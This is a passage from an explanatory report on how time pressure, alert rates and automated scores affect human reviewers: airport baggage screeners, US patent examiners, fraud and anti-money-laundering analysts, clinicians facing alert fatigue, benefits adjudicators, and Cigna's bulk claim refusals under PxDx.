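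The screeners caught 90% to 93% of the bombs, so even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 bombs that the machine missed. They also rejected most of the false alarms. Unlike the inexperienced radiologists who followed false AI findings, the screeners usually didn't follow the machine's errors, perhaps because they had often seen it fail. They rated their trust in it at only about 3 out of 7.

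Misplaced alarms did lead screeners to miss knives. Screeners in the groups that saw them caught about 8 percentage points fewer knives than screeners whose false alarms were all on harmless bags. In the group where every wrong alarm was misplaced, only half of the knives were in a bag with one. If those alarms caused the whole loss, detection in the affected bags fell by about 16 points. The screeners did not decide any faster, so haste does not explain the loss. They may have dealt with the alarm and then stopped searching. A reviewer who correctly dismisses an AI's warning can still miss the real problem elsewhere in the same case.

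The experiment's alarms were much more likely to be true than those at an airport. In the group whose wrong alarms were all on harmless bags, 48 of 80 alarms were true. Suppose that one bag in a million contains a bomb, and that the machine flags 80% of bombs and 5% of harmless bags. A million bags would then produce about 50,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 true ones. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with detectors of varying quality and found that their willingness to act on an alarm depended on the share of alarms that were true. Highly sensitive detectors helped a great deal when screeners performed poorly unaided, but added little when they already performed well.

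When fewer than half of the alarms are true, Huegli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond. The 2025 study goes further and recommends a second search of every bag that triggers the explosives alarm, whatever the screener thinks of the image. With a 5% false alarm rate, that means searching about 50 harmless bags per 1,000, which Huegli and colleagues think airports can manage without extra staff. Screeners still examine every image, but they can concentrate on finding guns, knives and bombs that the machine has missed.

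### CT scanners, remote rooms and alarm-only viewing

Airports are now installing the CT systems. Falconer (2026) reports in *Vienna Airport introduces next-generation CT scanners to streamline security experience* that Vienna has introduced them in all of its terminals, so passengers can leave liquids and electronics in their bags. This speeds up the queue, but a bag with a laptop and cables inside is harder to search by eye. Screeners get fuller images, and perhaps more of them per hour.

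In remote screening, people inspect images in a separate, quieter room. Airports want sessions longer than 20 minutes partly because screeners lose time walking to and from the checkpoint. *Airline security in the cloud* (Schlosser, 2026) describes the most extreme version so far, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States that removes the queue by analysing scans of checked bags while the plane is flying to the country. A long flight allows hours for a decision that checkpoint screeners have to make in seconds.

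Showing screeners only the images that trigger an alarm would save more time, but they would have no chance to catch the bombs the detector missed. In Huegli and colleagues' experiment, the detector alone flagged 75% of the bombs, and screeners who looked at every bag raised the total to at least 90%. With alarm-only viewing, the total could not exceed 75%, however careful the screeners were. However, bombs would be more common among the images screeners saw. If a detector flags 80% of bombs and 5% of harmless bags, bombs are about 16 times as common among the flagged images as among all bags. This should weaken the prevalence effect, unless bombs are so rare that screeners would still almost never see one.

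Alarm-only viewing would also require a machine that recognises guns and knives, which explosives detectors are not designed to find. Huegli and colleagues expect automated detection of such items to improve screening if it becomes accurate enough. Published results so far come mostly from research. Xinhua's *AI helps detect smuggled seahorses, shark fins in airport scans* (2026) describes Australian software that detects smuggled marine wildlife in CT scans of luggage with 92% accuracy, including 96% of seahorses but only 86% of sea cucumbers. Lead researcher Vanessa Pirotta says it should not replace people or sniffer dogs, because her team could only imitate smuggling methods that officials had already discovered. Projected threats have the same limitation, so a new kind of threat could get past both the machine and a screener who practised on the same library of images.

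Official figures on how such systems perform at working checkpoints are scarce, partly because governments keep them secret. GAO's report is the public version of a sensitive one, and the recommendations that followed the American undercover tests were classified.

### Fewer errors per case, more errors in total

The prevalence effect partly offsets the benefit of a more accurate AI. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, misses 30% of errors instead of 10%. The share of outputs with undetected errors then falls from 0.5% to 0.15%, whereas it would have fallen to 0.05% if the reviewer still missed only 10%.

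| | Old AI | Better AI | Better AI, ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI errors | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors that escape | 5 | 1.5 | 15 |

Each case is safer, because the chance of an escaped error falls from 5 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. But if the better AI also lets the organisation handle ten times as many cases, the number of escaped errors triples. The tenfold rise in volume cancels the tenfold fall in the error rate, so there are still 50 errors to catch, and the reviewer is three times as likely to miss each one. More errors escape than before once volume exceeds about 3.3 times its old level.

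These 15 escaped errors are far fewer than the 50 that would have escaped if other, equally careful reviewers had handled the extra 9,000 cases with the old AI. But they are 10 more than would have escaped if nobody had handled those cases.

The threefold rise in the miss rate is an assumption. In the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, a tenfold fall in prevalence, from 10% to 1%, nearly doubled the miss rate. If the rate doubled in this example, 10 errors would escape at the higher volume. The phone game suggests a worse outcome for very rare errors. Players missed items below 0.15% prevalence about nine times as often as items above 1% (73% against 8%). With a ninefold rise in the miss rate, making an error six times rarer would not reduce the number that escape, though some of the game's rare items may have been harder to see. These calculations also leave out time pressure. If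 the same reviewer has to get through all 10,000 cases in the time that 1,000 used to take, the miss rate will probably rise further.

Planting known errors could recover some of the loss. Raising prevalence from 0.5% back to 5% would take about 47 planted errors for every 1,000 real cases, which is under 5% more work. If that returned the miss rate to 10%, the number of real errors missed would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 cases, or from 15 to 5 at the higher volume. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that this would work only for errors that resemble the planted ones, so the organisation would have to keep updating those as the AI's mistakes changed.

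## What happens when time runs out: patent examination

Examiners at the US Patent Office have an average of 20 hours for each application, according to GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality* (2025). They have far more time per case than radiologists or baggage screeners, but they must use it to read the application, search for earlier inventions, write a decision and answer the applicant's arguments. The Patent Office sets these hours and reduces them when it promotes an examiner, so researchers can measure how having less time per case changes decisions.

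### Why a shortage of time leads to more grants

US law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who wants to refuse it must find a legal ground and explain it in writing. Otherwise the examiner must grant the patent, which requires almost no justification.

The two grounds for rejection that take the most time are that the invention isn't new and that it is obvious. Both require searching the prior art, meaning earlier patents, scientific articles and other publications. One document that covers the whole invention is enough to show that it isn't new. To show that it is obvious, an examiner usually starts with a document that covers part of the invention and argues that a skilled person would have known how to fill in the rest. Obviousness rejections generally take longer than any other kind.

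Suppose 40 of 100 applications don't deserve a patent, and an examiner with enough time finds grounds to refuse 36 of them. The examiner grants 64 patents, 4 of them undeserved. With less time, the examiner finds grounds to refuse only 24 and grants 76 patents, 16 of them undeserved. The 60 deserving applicants get their patents either way. If the default were refusal, as it is in some reviews of benefit or insurance claims, running out of time would hurt deserving applicants instead.

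A hurried examiner could also write a vague rejection. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, think time pressure is unlikely to make this more common, because even a weak rejection takes longer to write than a grant, and the applicant's reply creates more work. Rejected applicants can file again as often as they like. *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), a policy paper by the same researchers, reports that repeat filings made up about 40% of applications in 2016. The Patent Office also has a financial reason to grant, since fees that only patent holders pay cover more than half of its patent budget.

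### Fewer hours after each promotion

Law professors Frakes and Wasserman analysed about 1.2 million applications that some 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion on the federal pay scale, the General Schedule (GS), cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner at GS-14 has about half the time allowed at GS-7. Examiners in complex fields get more hours at every grade.

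| Grade | Hours: compound tools | Hours: artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Rise after adjusting for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial authority to sign decisions | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
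| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Both estimates compare each examiner's decisions with their own at lower grades, so they aren't distorted if lenient examiners are more likely to be promoted. Halving an examiner's time is associated with a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate, which averaged 68% across the sample.

Better applications are unlikely to explain the extra grants, because supervisors assign applications almost at random within small groups of examiners who cover the same technology. Frakes and Wasserman also checked two features of applications that examiners can't influence: whether the applicant was a large organisation and whether it had already filed abroad. The share of applications with each feature changed little as examiners were promoted.

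Examiners also seemed to search less. Each patent lists the relevant prior art, and the share found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14 (the average was 55%). After adjusting for experience, the fall was only 2 points. Obviousness rejections fell by 5 points as a share of all rejections, from an average of 45%. The rates of other types of rejection levelled off but did not fall, which fits a shortage of time better than general laziness.

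These changes are small compared with the rise in grants, perhaps because the measures are crude. The data show whether an application received an obviousness rejection, but not how many of the applicant's claims it covered or how hard it was to overcome. An examiner who wrote the same number of rejections but argued them less thoroughly would look the same in the data.

### Lost time or growing experience

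Examiners might grant more applications as they rise because experience has made them better at recognising good ones, or because they have grown complacent. The timing of promotions helps to separate these effects from the effect of having less time. Over three-quarters of examiners who reach GS-14 stay there for more than a year, and over a fifth stay for at least eight years, gaining experience while their allotted hours stay the same.

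Frakes and Wasserman found that the grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell as examiners stayed at the same grade. If experience explained the extra grants, the rate would have climbed steadily within each grade. Examiners' grant rate was about 8 points higher when they had just reached GS-14 than when they were new to GS-12. By their ninth year at GS-14, it had dropped by more than 5 points. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners learn to build rejections more efficiently, until the next promotion leaves them less time to do it.

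Their other results are less clear. When they estimated the effect of experience separately, they found that grant rates rose by about 7 points in an examiner's first few years, then slowly returned to the starting level. The later decline within grades also relies on examiners who waited unusually long for promotion, except at GS-14, where long stays are normal. In *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), which they sent to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman called separating the effects of promotion and experience "a very challenging statistical exercise", especially at the lower grades. They urged the Office to run controlled experiments.

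Promotion changes more than examiners' hours, so other changes could explain the higher grant rates. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign off some or all of their own decisions, and less supervision could have made them more lenient. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no such authority. Supervisors might have informally relaxed their checks after those promotions, but that would fit the later fall in grant rates only if they then tightened the checks again. Higher pay is an unlikely cause because examiners also receive raises within a grade, without a similar jump in grants.

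The Patent Office might also promote examiners just as they begin to grant more patents. Frakes and Wasserman reply that examiners who rose quickly tended to have lower grant rates than those who rose slowly. They also followed only the examiners who went from GS-7 to GS-14 during the study, and found that their grant rates rose by about 10 points. That supports the direction of the main result, though the comparable estimate for all examiners is much larger, at 18.6 points.

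### Whether the extra patents are invalid

More grants would do no harm if the additional inventions deserved patents, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Overall, 44% of the inventions won approval from both offices, and that share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

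The 7-point drop is an average over all GS-14 patents, most of which examiners would also have granted with more time. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the overall grant rate would fall by 14 points, to about 54%, if everyone had GS-7 hours. Adding 18.6 points gives a GS-14 grant rate of about 72%, so examiners with GS-7 hours would not have granted roughly a quarter of GS-14 patents. For the average to drop by 7 points, that quarter must succeed abroad roughly 23% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest.

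The 23% is a rough estimate. Statistical error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from under 10% to about 40%, and the calculation assumes that promotion has the same effect on applications also filed abroad as on other applications. But the estimate suggests that the extra patents are much weaker than the rest, although some would probably have survived a longer examination.

Failure abroad doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid. Even among patents from GS-7 examiners, who had the most time, about half failed to win approval from both foreign offices. Some applicants probably abandoned applications for commercial reasons. Frakes and Wasserman accept that the comparison is imperfect and conclude only that the extra patents are more questionable than typical ones.

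### Drug patents

In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) returned to the question using the exact date of each promotion. They studied drug patents, where a wrong decision can be especially expensive. A drug company usually patents the active ingredient first and later seeks secondary patents on features such as the dose or whether the drug is a tablet or a gel. Makers of cheaper generic copies must wait for these patents to expire or challenge them in court.

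Frakes and Wasserman estimated each patent's validity from indirect markers. After an examiner was promoted, the likelihood that their secondary patents were valid dropped by 10 points, then recovered within a year. Promotions had no such effect on active-ingredient patents, which examiners can check relatively quickly because the Patent Office has long had good tools for searching chemical structures.

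The study also used a change unrelated to promotion, when the Patent Office gave all examiners two more hours per application in 2010. The validity marker for secondary patents rose. Changes in an individual's pay, supervision or experience can't easily explain that rise. This test is also imperfect, because in the same year the Office changed how examiners earn credit for their work and how it appraises them.

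The recovery within a year suggests that examiners can partly adapt to having less time. If so, the drop just after a promotion overstates the lasting damage from a single cut of 10% to 15%. This pattern is weak evidence about the effects of a much larger cut, or of cuts that come faster than examiners can adjust.

### What more time would cost and save

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that longer patent examinations aren't worth the money. Few patents are ever licensed or litigated, so it may be cheaper to let judges examine those few carefully. Frakes and Wasserman disputed this in 2017. They estimated that giving all examiners GS-7 hours would prevent 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year, and that the savings in litigation costs would more than pay for the extra examination time.

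For drugs, they could also count the effect on prices. They estimate that 50% more examination time would make secondary patents 10 percentage points less likely to be invalid. Spending that extra time on one year's applications would bring forward generic competition by a total of 18.5 years, or about one year for each of nearly 19 drugs. The litigation savings and the overall economic gain would each be at least about twice the cost of the extra time, and consumers would gain far more than that.

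These figures depend on assumptions about which patents are invalid, how long they delay generics and how much prices fall once generics enter the market. Few patents on other products affect prices this much, so the case for spending more time on an application for a fishing lure is weaker.

With a fixed budget, longer examinations also mean fewer decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025) put the US backlog at over 830,000 applications, and waiting years for a decision hurts inventors. In their comments to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman suggest raising fees to pay for more examination time. A cheaper option is to move some hours from junior to senior examiners and spread the cut in hours that comes with each promotion over the following year.

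### Output targets and quality checks

More recent evidence suggests that examiners still feel short of time. GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners. In most groups, examiners said they often don't complete a thorough search of the prior art. Examiners receive bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality. One said that asking for more time was "a cardinal sin" in their unit. Participants in every group described colleagues working unpaid or during paid leave to meet their targets, though GAO did not measure how common this was.

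The Patent Office replied that examiners have enough time. In fiscal year 2023, over 45% exceeded their output targets by more than 3%, and fewer than 6% fell seriously short. But these figures don't show that examiners maintained quality, because an examiner who responds to pressure by granting more patents will also meet the target. The Office also points out that applicants are satisfied, but they have little reason to complain about receiving an undeserved patent.

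The Office has better evidence from its quality reviewers, who check a random sample of about 12,000 decisions a year. The share with at least one legal error fell from 22.5% in fiscal 2020 to 16.5% in fiscal 2023. The Office links this to a 2019 review that increased examination time by an average of 9%. But the added time took effect at the start of fiscal 2020, so the comparison includes no year from before the increase. In 2021, the Office also gave quality more weight in examiners' appraisals. GAO notes that the Office never rigorously tested the effect of either change.

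Supervisors' checks are much less informative. A supervisor reviews at least two of each examiner's decisions per quarter, or about 6% of the total. For examiners at GS-12 and above, the official error rate is the number of reviews that find a clear error divided by all the decisions the examiner issued, including those nobody reviewed. If an examiner issues 133 decisions in a year and all eight reviewed ones contain clear errors, the error rate is only 6%. If the examiner issues twice as many decisions and reviews still find eight with clear errors, the rate falls to 3%.

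GAO confirms that an examiner can pass even if every reviewed decision contains an error. Supervisors don't have to choose decisions for review at random, and they can leave some errors out of an appraisal. Still, more than 400 examiners left between fiscal 2021 and the Office's reply in 2025 after the Office took action over the quality of their work.

### AI search tools

Prior-art search takes 40% to 50% of examination time, so it is an obvious task for AI. The Patent Office has given examiners one tool that finds documents similar to a patent they have selected and another that finds documents similar to the application. By September 2023, examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with such tools. The Office believes they save time and help examiners find the best prior art earlier. But in its surveys that year, examiners said the available AI tools made their work take longer and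 weren't yet useful.

A separate automated system, introduced in 2020, assigns applications by matching their technical classification to each examiner's past work. Examiners complain that it often sends them unfamiliar technology, which takes longer to review. Because getting an application reassigned also takes time, many examiners review it anyway.

GAO found that the Patent Office tracks how often examiners use the AI search tools but has not assessed whether the tools help them find better prior art. Without that assessment, the Office can't show that the tools improve decisions. The usage figures also don't show whether examiners save time, or whether they spend any time saved on closer scrutiny or on more applications.

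The choice matters because so much time is involved. If a tool halved a ten-hour search, the examiner would gain five hours to compare documents and argue that an invention is obvious. Or the Office could cut the allotment from 20 hours to 15 and expect a third more decisions. That needn't lower quality if the tool finds the same documents faster. The drug study offers some support for this, since promotions did no visible harm where examiners already had good search tools. But if the tool only finds documents, the examiner still has to turn them into an argument.

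The Patent Office says it will monitor efficiency gains from its tools to keep examination time "properly calibrated". It could therefore shorten the time it allots for examination, and the backlog gives it a reason to do so.

Applicants can also use AI. Examiners already complain that some applicants submit very long lists of earlier patents, or rewrite their claims after the first rejection, when examiners have much less time. One examiner reported having four hours for a final rejection. Software that drafts text could make both tactics easier, and reading the extra material leaves examiners less time to look for grounds to refuse. The Office partly allows for this by giving more hours to applications with longer descriptions, more claims or longer lists of prior art.

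A small test at the Patent Office suggests that examiners could postpone some of this reading. About 41% of the lists with more than 100 references took examiners three to four hours each to review. In a second phase, some examiners decided whether an invention was patentable before they looked at the applicant's list. About 93% then kept their first decision, according to preliminary results. The Office could test its AI search tools similarly by having examiners decide without them first, then counting how often the AI's results change the decision.

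## Clearing queues of alerts: fraud and claims review

Analysts who check payments for fraud have far less time per case than patent examiners, often about a minute. They see only the cases that software puts in their queue, so a fraud can get through because the software never flagged it or because the analyst cleared it. Insurance doctors and benefits staff work through similar queues, but when they hurry, they may refuse a valid claim.

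### From score to alert

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how an online retailer reviews card payments for fraud. A model scores every payment from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Payments in between, about one in seven, go to an analyst, along with some that the retailer's own rules flag. The analyst checks the addresses, the goods, the device and the card's history, then approves the payment, declines it or escalates it to a senior colleague.

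The alert thresholds determine the analysts' workload. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and analysts need six minutes to review each alert.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Share of legitimate payments flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| True alerts | 800 | 500 |
| False alerts | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 7% | 33% |
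| Analyst hours per day | 1,079 | 150 |
| Frauds that no analyst sees | 200 | 500 |

At the low threshold, the model is right about 99% of legitimate payments, yet 93% of its alerts are false. If $p$ is the prevalence of fraud, $c$ the share of frauds flagged and $f$ the share of legitimate payments flagged, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are true}=\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, even a small $f$ produces far more false alerts than true ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes this as a primary driver of alert fatigue in computer security too.

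The high threshold cuts the work by 86%, but more frauds go unreviewed. If analysts stop 55% of the frauds they review, the bank stops 440 a day with the low threshold and 275 with the high one. To make up the difference, analysts would have to stop 88% of the frauds in the shorter queue. That might be possible with more time per case and fewer false alerts, but there isn't enough published data to tell. The six minutes and the 55% come from *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, which had to assume both figures. It notes that no public source reports how long analysts spend on a case.

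An alert threshold chosen to suit a very small team can miss nearly all laundering. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), a model tuned to produce few false alerts finds only about 3.8% of it, leaving the rest to tips, shared intelligence and audits.

### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank limited its alerts about possible money laundering to the number its staff could handle. It capped the six searches that generated the most alerts, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a ruling by the US Treasury's financial-crime agency. One employee wrote that the number of alerts investigated was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In 2012, the bank had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators.

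The bank knew that the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity. Its investigators regularly examined a sample of cases just below the alert thresholds, and in the year to November 2011, on average, half of them led to a suspicious activity report, which banks must file with the government. A report doesn't prove a crime, but a threshold with that many reportable cases just below it is much too high. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012. It later filed more than 2,000 overdue reports on transactions worth over $700 million, and FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty.

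The investigators may have carefully handled every alert they received, so timing them or planting errors in their queue would not have revealed this problem. Sampling cases that scored below the alert threshold checks the software's decisions, just as auditing accepted cases checks a human reviewer's.

A better model can increase the number of alerts without wasting more of the analysts' time. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. In a month of live use by three analysts, it produced 302 alerts, up from 211 under the old rules, and the share worth pursuing rose from 61% to over 89%. False alerts must have fallen from about 82 to 33 or fewer. But each analyst had only about five alerts per working day, so the trial didn't test what happens when analysts are overloaded. The system also explained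 each alert, and if the analysts themselves judged which alerts were worth pursuing, persuasive explanations could have raised the 89% figure.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts as they multiply. It might happen because useless alerts make the useful ones hard to pick out, or because people get used to alerts and stop noticing them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

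Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

The first of these effects is large enough for extra reminders to backfire. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If they accepted 20%, they would act on 0.64 per visit. With one more reminder, acceptance would drop to 14%, and they would act on only 0.59. This assumes that the additional reminders caused the drop, which an observational study can't prove. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to have more illnesses, and their doctors may have more urgent things to do.

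Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload, but they measured it by patients and visits per year. A part-time clinician with few patients can still be rushed at every appointment, so the result is weak evidence about time pressure.

They also found no sign of habituation to six newly introduced reminders. But computer users in the study by Vance and colleagues became less likely to heed security warnings over three weeks, and Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to overturn those results, but they suggest that habituation isn't inevitable when each alert concerns a different patient.

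Nobody checked which dismissals in this study were mistakes. A doctor may dismiss a repeated vaccine reminder, for example, because the patient has already refused. Ancker and colleagues also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug warnings. The rate could fall that far even if no pharmacist paid any more attention. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 warnings and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

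Banks and payment companies have published little that compares with these records, so claims about how their analysts respond to growing queues rest mostly on inference from medicine and computer security. Alerts in those fields interrupt other work, whereas reviewing alerts is a fraud analyst's whole job, which may reduce or increase fatigue.

### Fraud analysts with and without a model's score

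Two experiments with the same three professional analysts measured how a model's score affects their judgement. Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, took part in both. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first gave the analysts only the details of each payment, then added the score, then added an explanation listing the six details that most influenced the score. Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with more payments, 15% of which were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real queue.

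| | Seconds per case | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half fraudulent (2021)** | | | | |
| Payment details only | 60 | 62% | 36% | 16% |
| With score | 45 | 51% | 25% | 20% |
| With score and explanation | 43–50 | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% |
| **15% fraudulent (2022)** | | | | |
| Payment details only | 79 | 77% | 49% | 19% |
| With score | 51 | 82% | 49% | 12% |
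| With score and explanation | 58–67 | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments. It also made them more accurate in the second, but in the first they were no more accurate than chance. The fraud rate may explain part of the difference, because analysts who are used to a 15% fraud rate will approve too many payments when half are fraudulent. The first experiment also had only 200 payments in each of the first two stages.

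But accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts who used the score. The score helped them decline fewer legitimate payments, but they caught no more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated how much revenue the retailer lost to the analysts' mistakes, and found that the score did not significantly reduce this loss.

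The study added ten minutes for each case that an analyst escalated, to allow for the senior colleague's time. With the score, escalations fell from 5.9% of cases to 2.2%. If the averages in the table include the added time, as the study's description implies, fewer escalations account for 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case, and the analysts' own time fell only from about 44 seconds to 38. So the score saved time mainly by reducing second opinions, and had little effect on how long the first analyst spent on each case.

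In the second experiment, explanations made the analysts slower and more confident but did not improve their decisions. Analysts caught about 10 percentage points less fraud with explanations than with the score alone, though with so few frauds, this difference could be due to chance. Explanations made of randomly chosen details worked about as well as real ones. The analysts always went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have affected all of these comparisons.

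### The Colorado trial

AI can also help a reviewer gather facts. When a worker in Colorado claims unemployment benefit, an adjudicator may have to send questions to the worker and the former employer before deciding whether the worker qualifies. Stanford researchers built an assistant that suggests topics for these questions and drafts them. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested it with eight adjudicators on old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator worked one week with the assistant and one week without it, in random order, and together they produced 788 drafts. Quality reviewers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

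The assistant saved an average of four seconds per draft, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the reviewers saw no difference in quality. Adjudicators finished some easy claims faster, but on complex ones the time they spent editing cancelled out the time saved on writing. They also asked slightly more questions (4.3 on average, up from 3.8). All eight called the tool useful, but only half thought it saved time.

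In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the assistant's unedited drafts to the questions Colorado had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators in the trial may have been better than average, or more careful because they knew others would judge their work. They also had no backlog. If that was the reason, having no backlog improved their work about as much as the AI would have. An agency that compared the tool only with its old records would have credited the whole gain to AI.

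Magesh and colleagues found little sign that adjudicators relied on the assistant too much. Adjudicators sent 22% of its drafts unchanged and discarded only 1%, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the assistant's originals. But the researchers planted no wrong suggestions, so the trial didn't measure how often adjudicators would catch one. The 22% could be drafts that needed no changes or drafts that nobody read closely. The model was also small and is now old, since it had to run on the state's own secure system.

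The Stanford study of debt-collection cases, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, provides more direct evidence. Law students using its AI assistant caught most of the real mistakes it made. For every kind of mistake they accepted, some students working without AI had judged the same point correctly, but overall the assistant prevented more errors than it caused. The students had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four.

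### Bulk sign-off at Cigna

The best-known case of very fast review involves Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff, found that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in two months through a system called PxDx. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours altogether.

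PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, used a list drawn up by Cigna staff rather than machine learning. The list set out the diagnoses for which the company would pay for a given test or treatment, and software picked out claims whose codes didn't match. According to the former staff, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one of the former staff said it took ten seconds to do 50.

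At that speed, the doctors were only signing refusals that the list had already determined, because many states require a doctor's signature. PxDx therefore isn't evidence of how judgement deteriorates when reviewers hurry. It also didn't always replace a careful review, because Cigna had been paying many small claims without looking at them. This was cheaper than a full review, which could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had paid every claim for one nerve test. By adding the test to the list, it expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year, still without examining them, and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

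Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx is meant to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the company argued in court that the lawsuits rest on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

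No court has yet settled the dispute. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let a class action by patients against Cigna continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, because the patients had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again. In August 2026, both sides were still asking for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

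Cigna's other reviews come closer to hurried judgement. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. A former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do these cases well in that time. Four minutes is 200 times the PxDx average and enough for a doctor to form a view, but perhaps not to read a long file.

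### Who bears the error

As in patent examination, the default outcome determines who suffers when a reviewer has too little time. It also affects whether the institution learns of its mistakes.

| Mistake | Who bears the cost | How it may come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer approves a fraudulent card payment | Mostly the retailer | The cardholder disputes the charge |
| Bank clears a laundering alert | The public | A later audit or police inquiry |
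| Court grants a faulty debt claim | The debtor | The debtor challenges it |
| Insurer refuses a valid claim | The patient | The patient appeals |

The retailer has the strongest reason to review carefully, because when it approves a fraudulent order it loses the goods and has to refund the cardholder. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the patient objects, and patients seldom do. Debtors seldom object either. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond. The debt-collection study found that the court there had granted all 92 requests for judgment in a random sample, including six that it should have refused because of defects.

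### What appeals can show

Appeal figures cover only the refusals that people appeal, so they leave the overall error rate uncertain. *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (Economy for Everyone, 2026) quotes figures from the research organisation KFF on Medicare Advantage, the private version of US public health insurance for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refused requests for advance approval, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, so about 9% of all refusals were overturned. The error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

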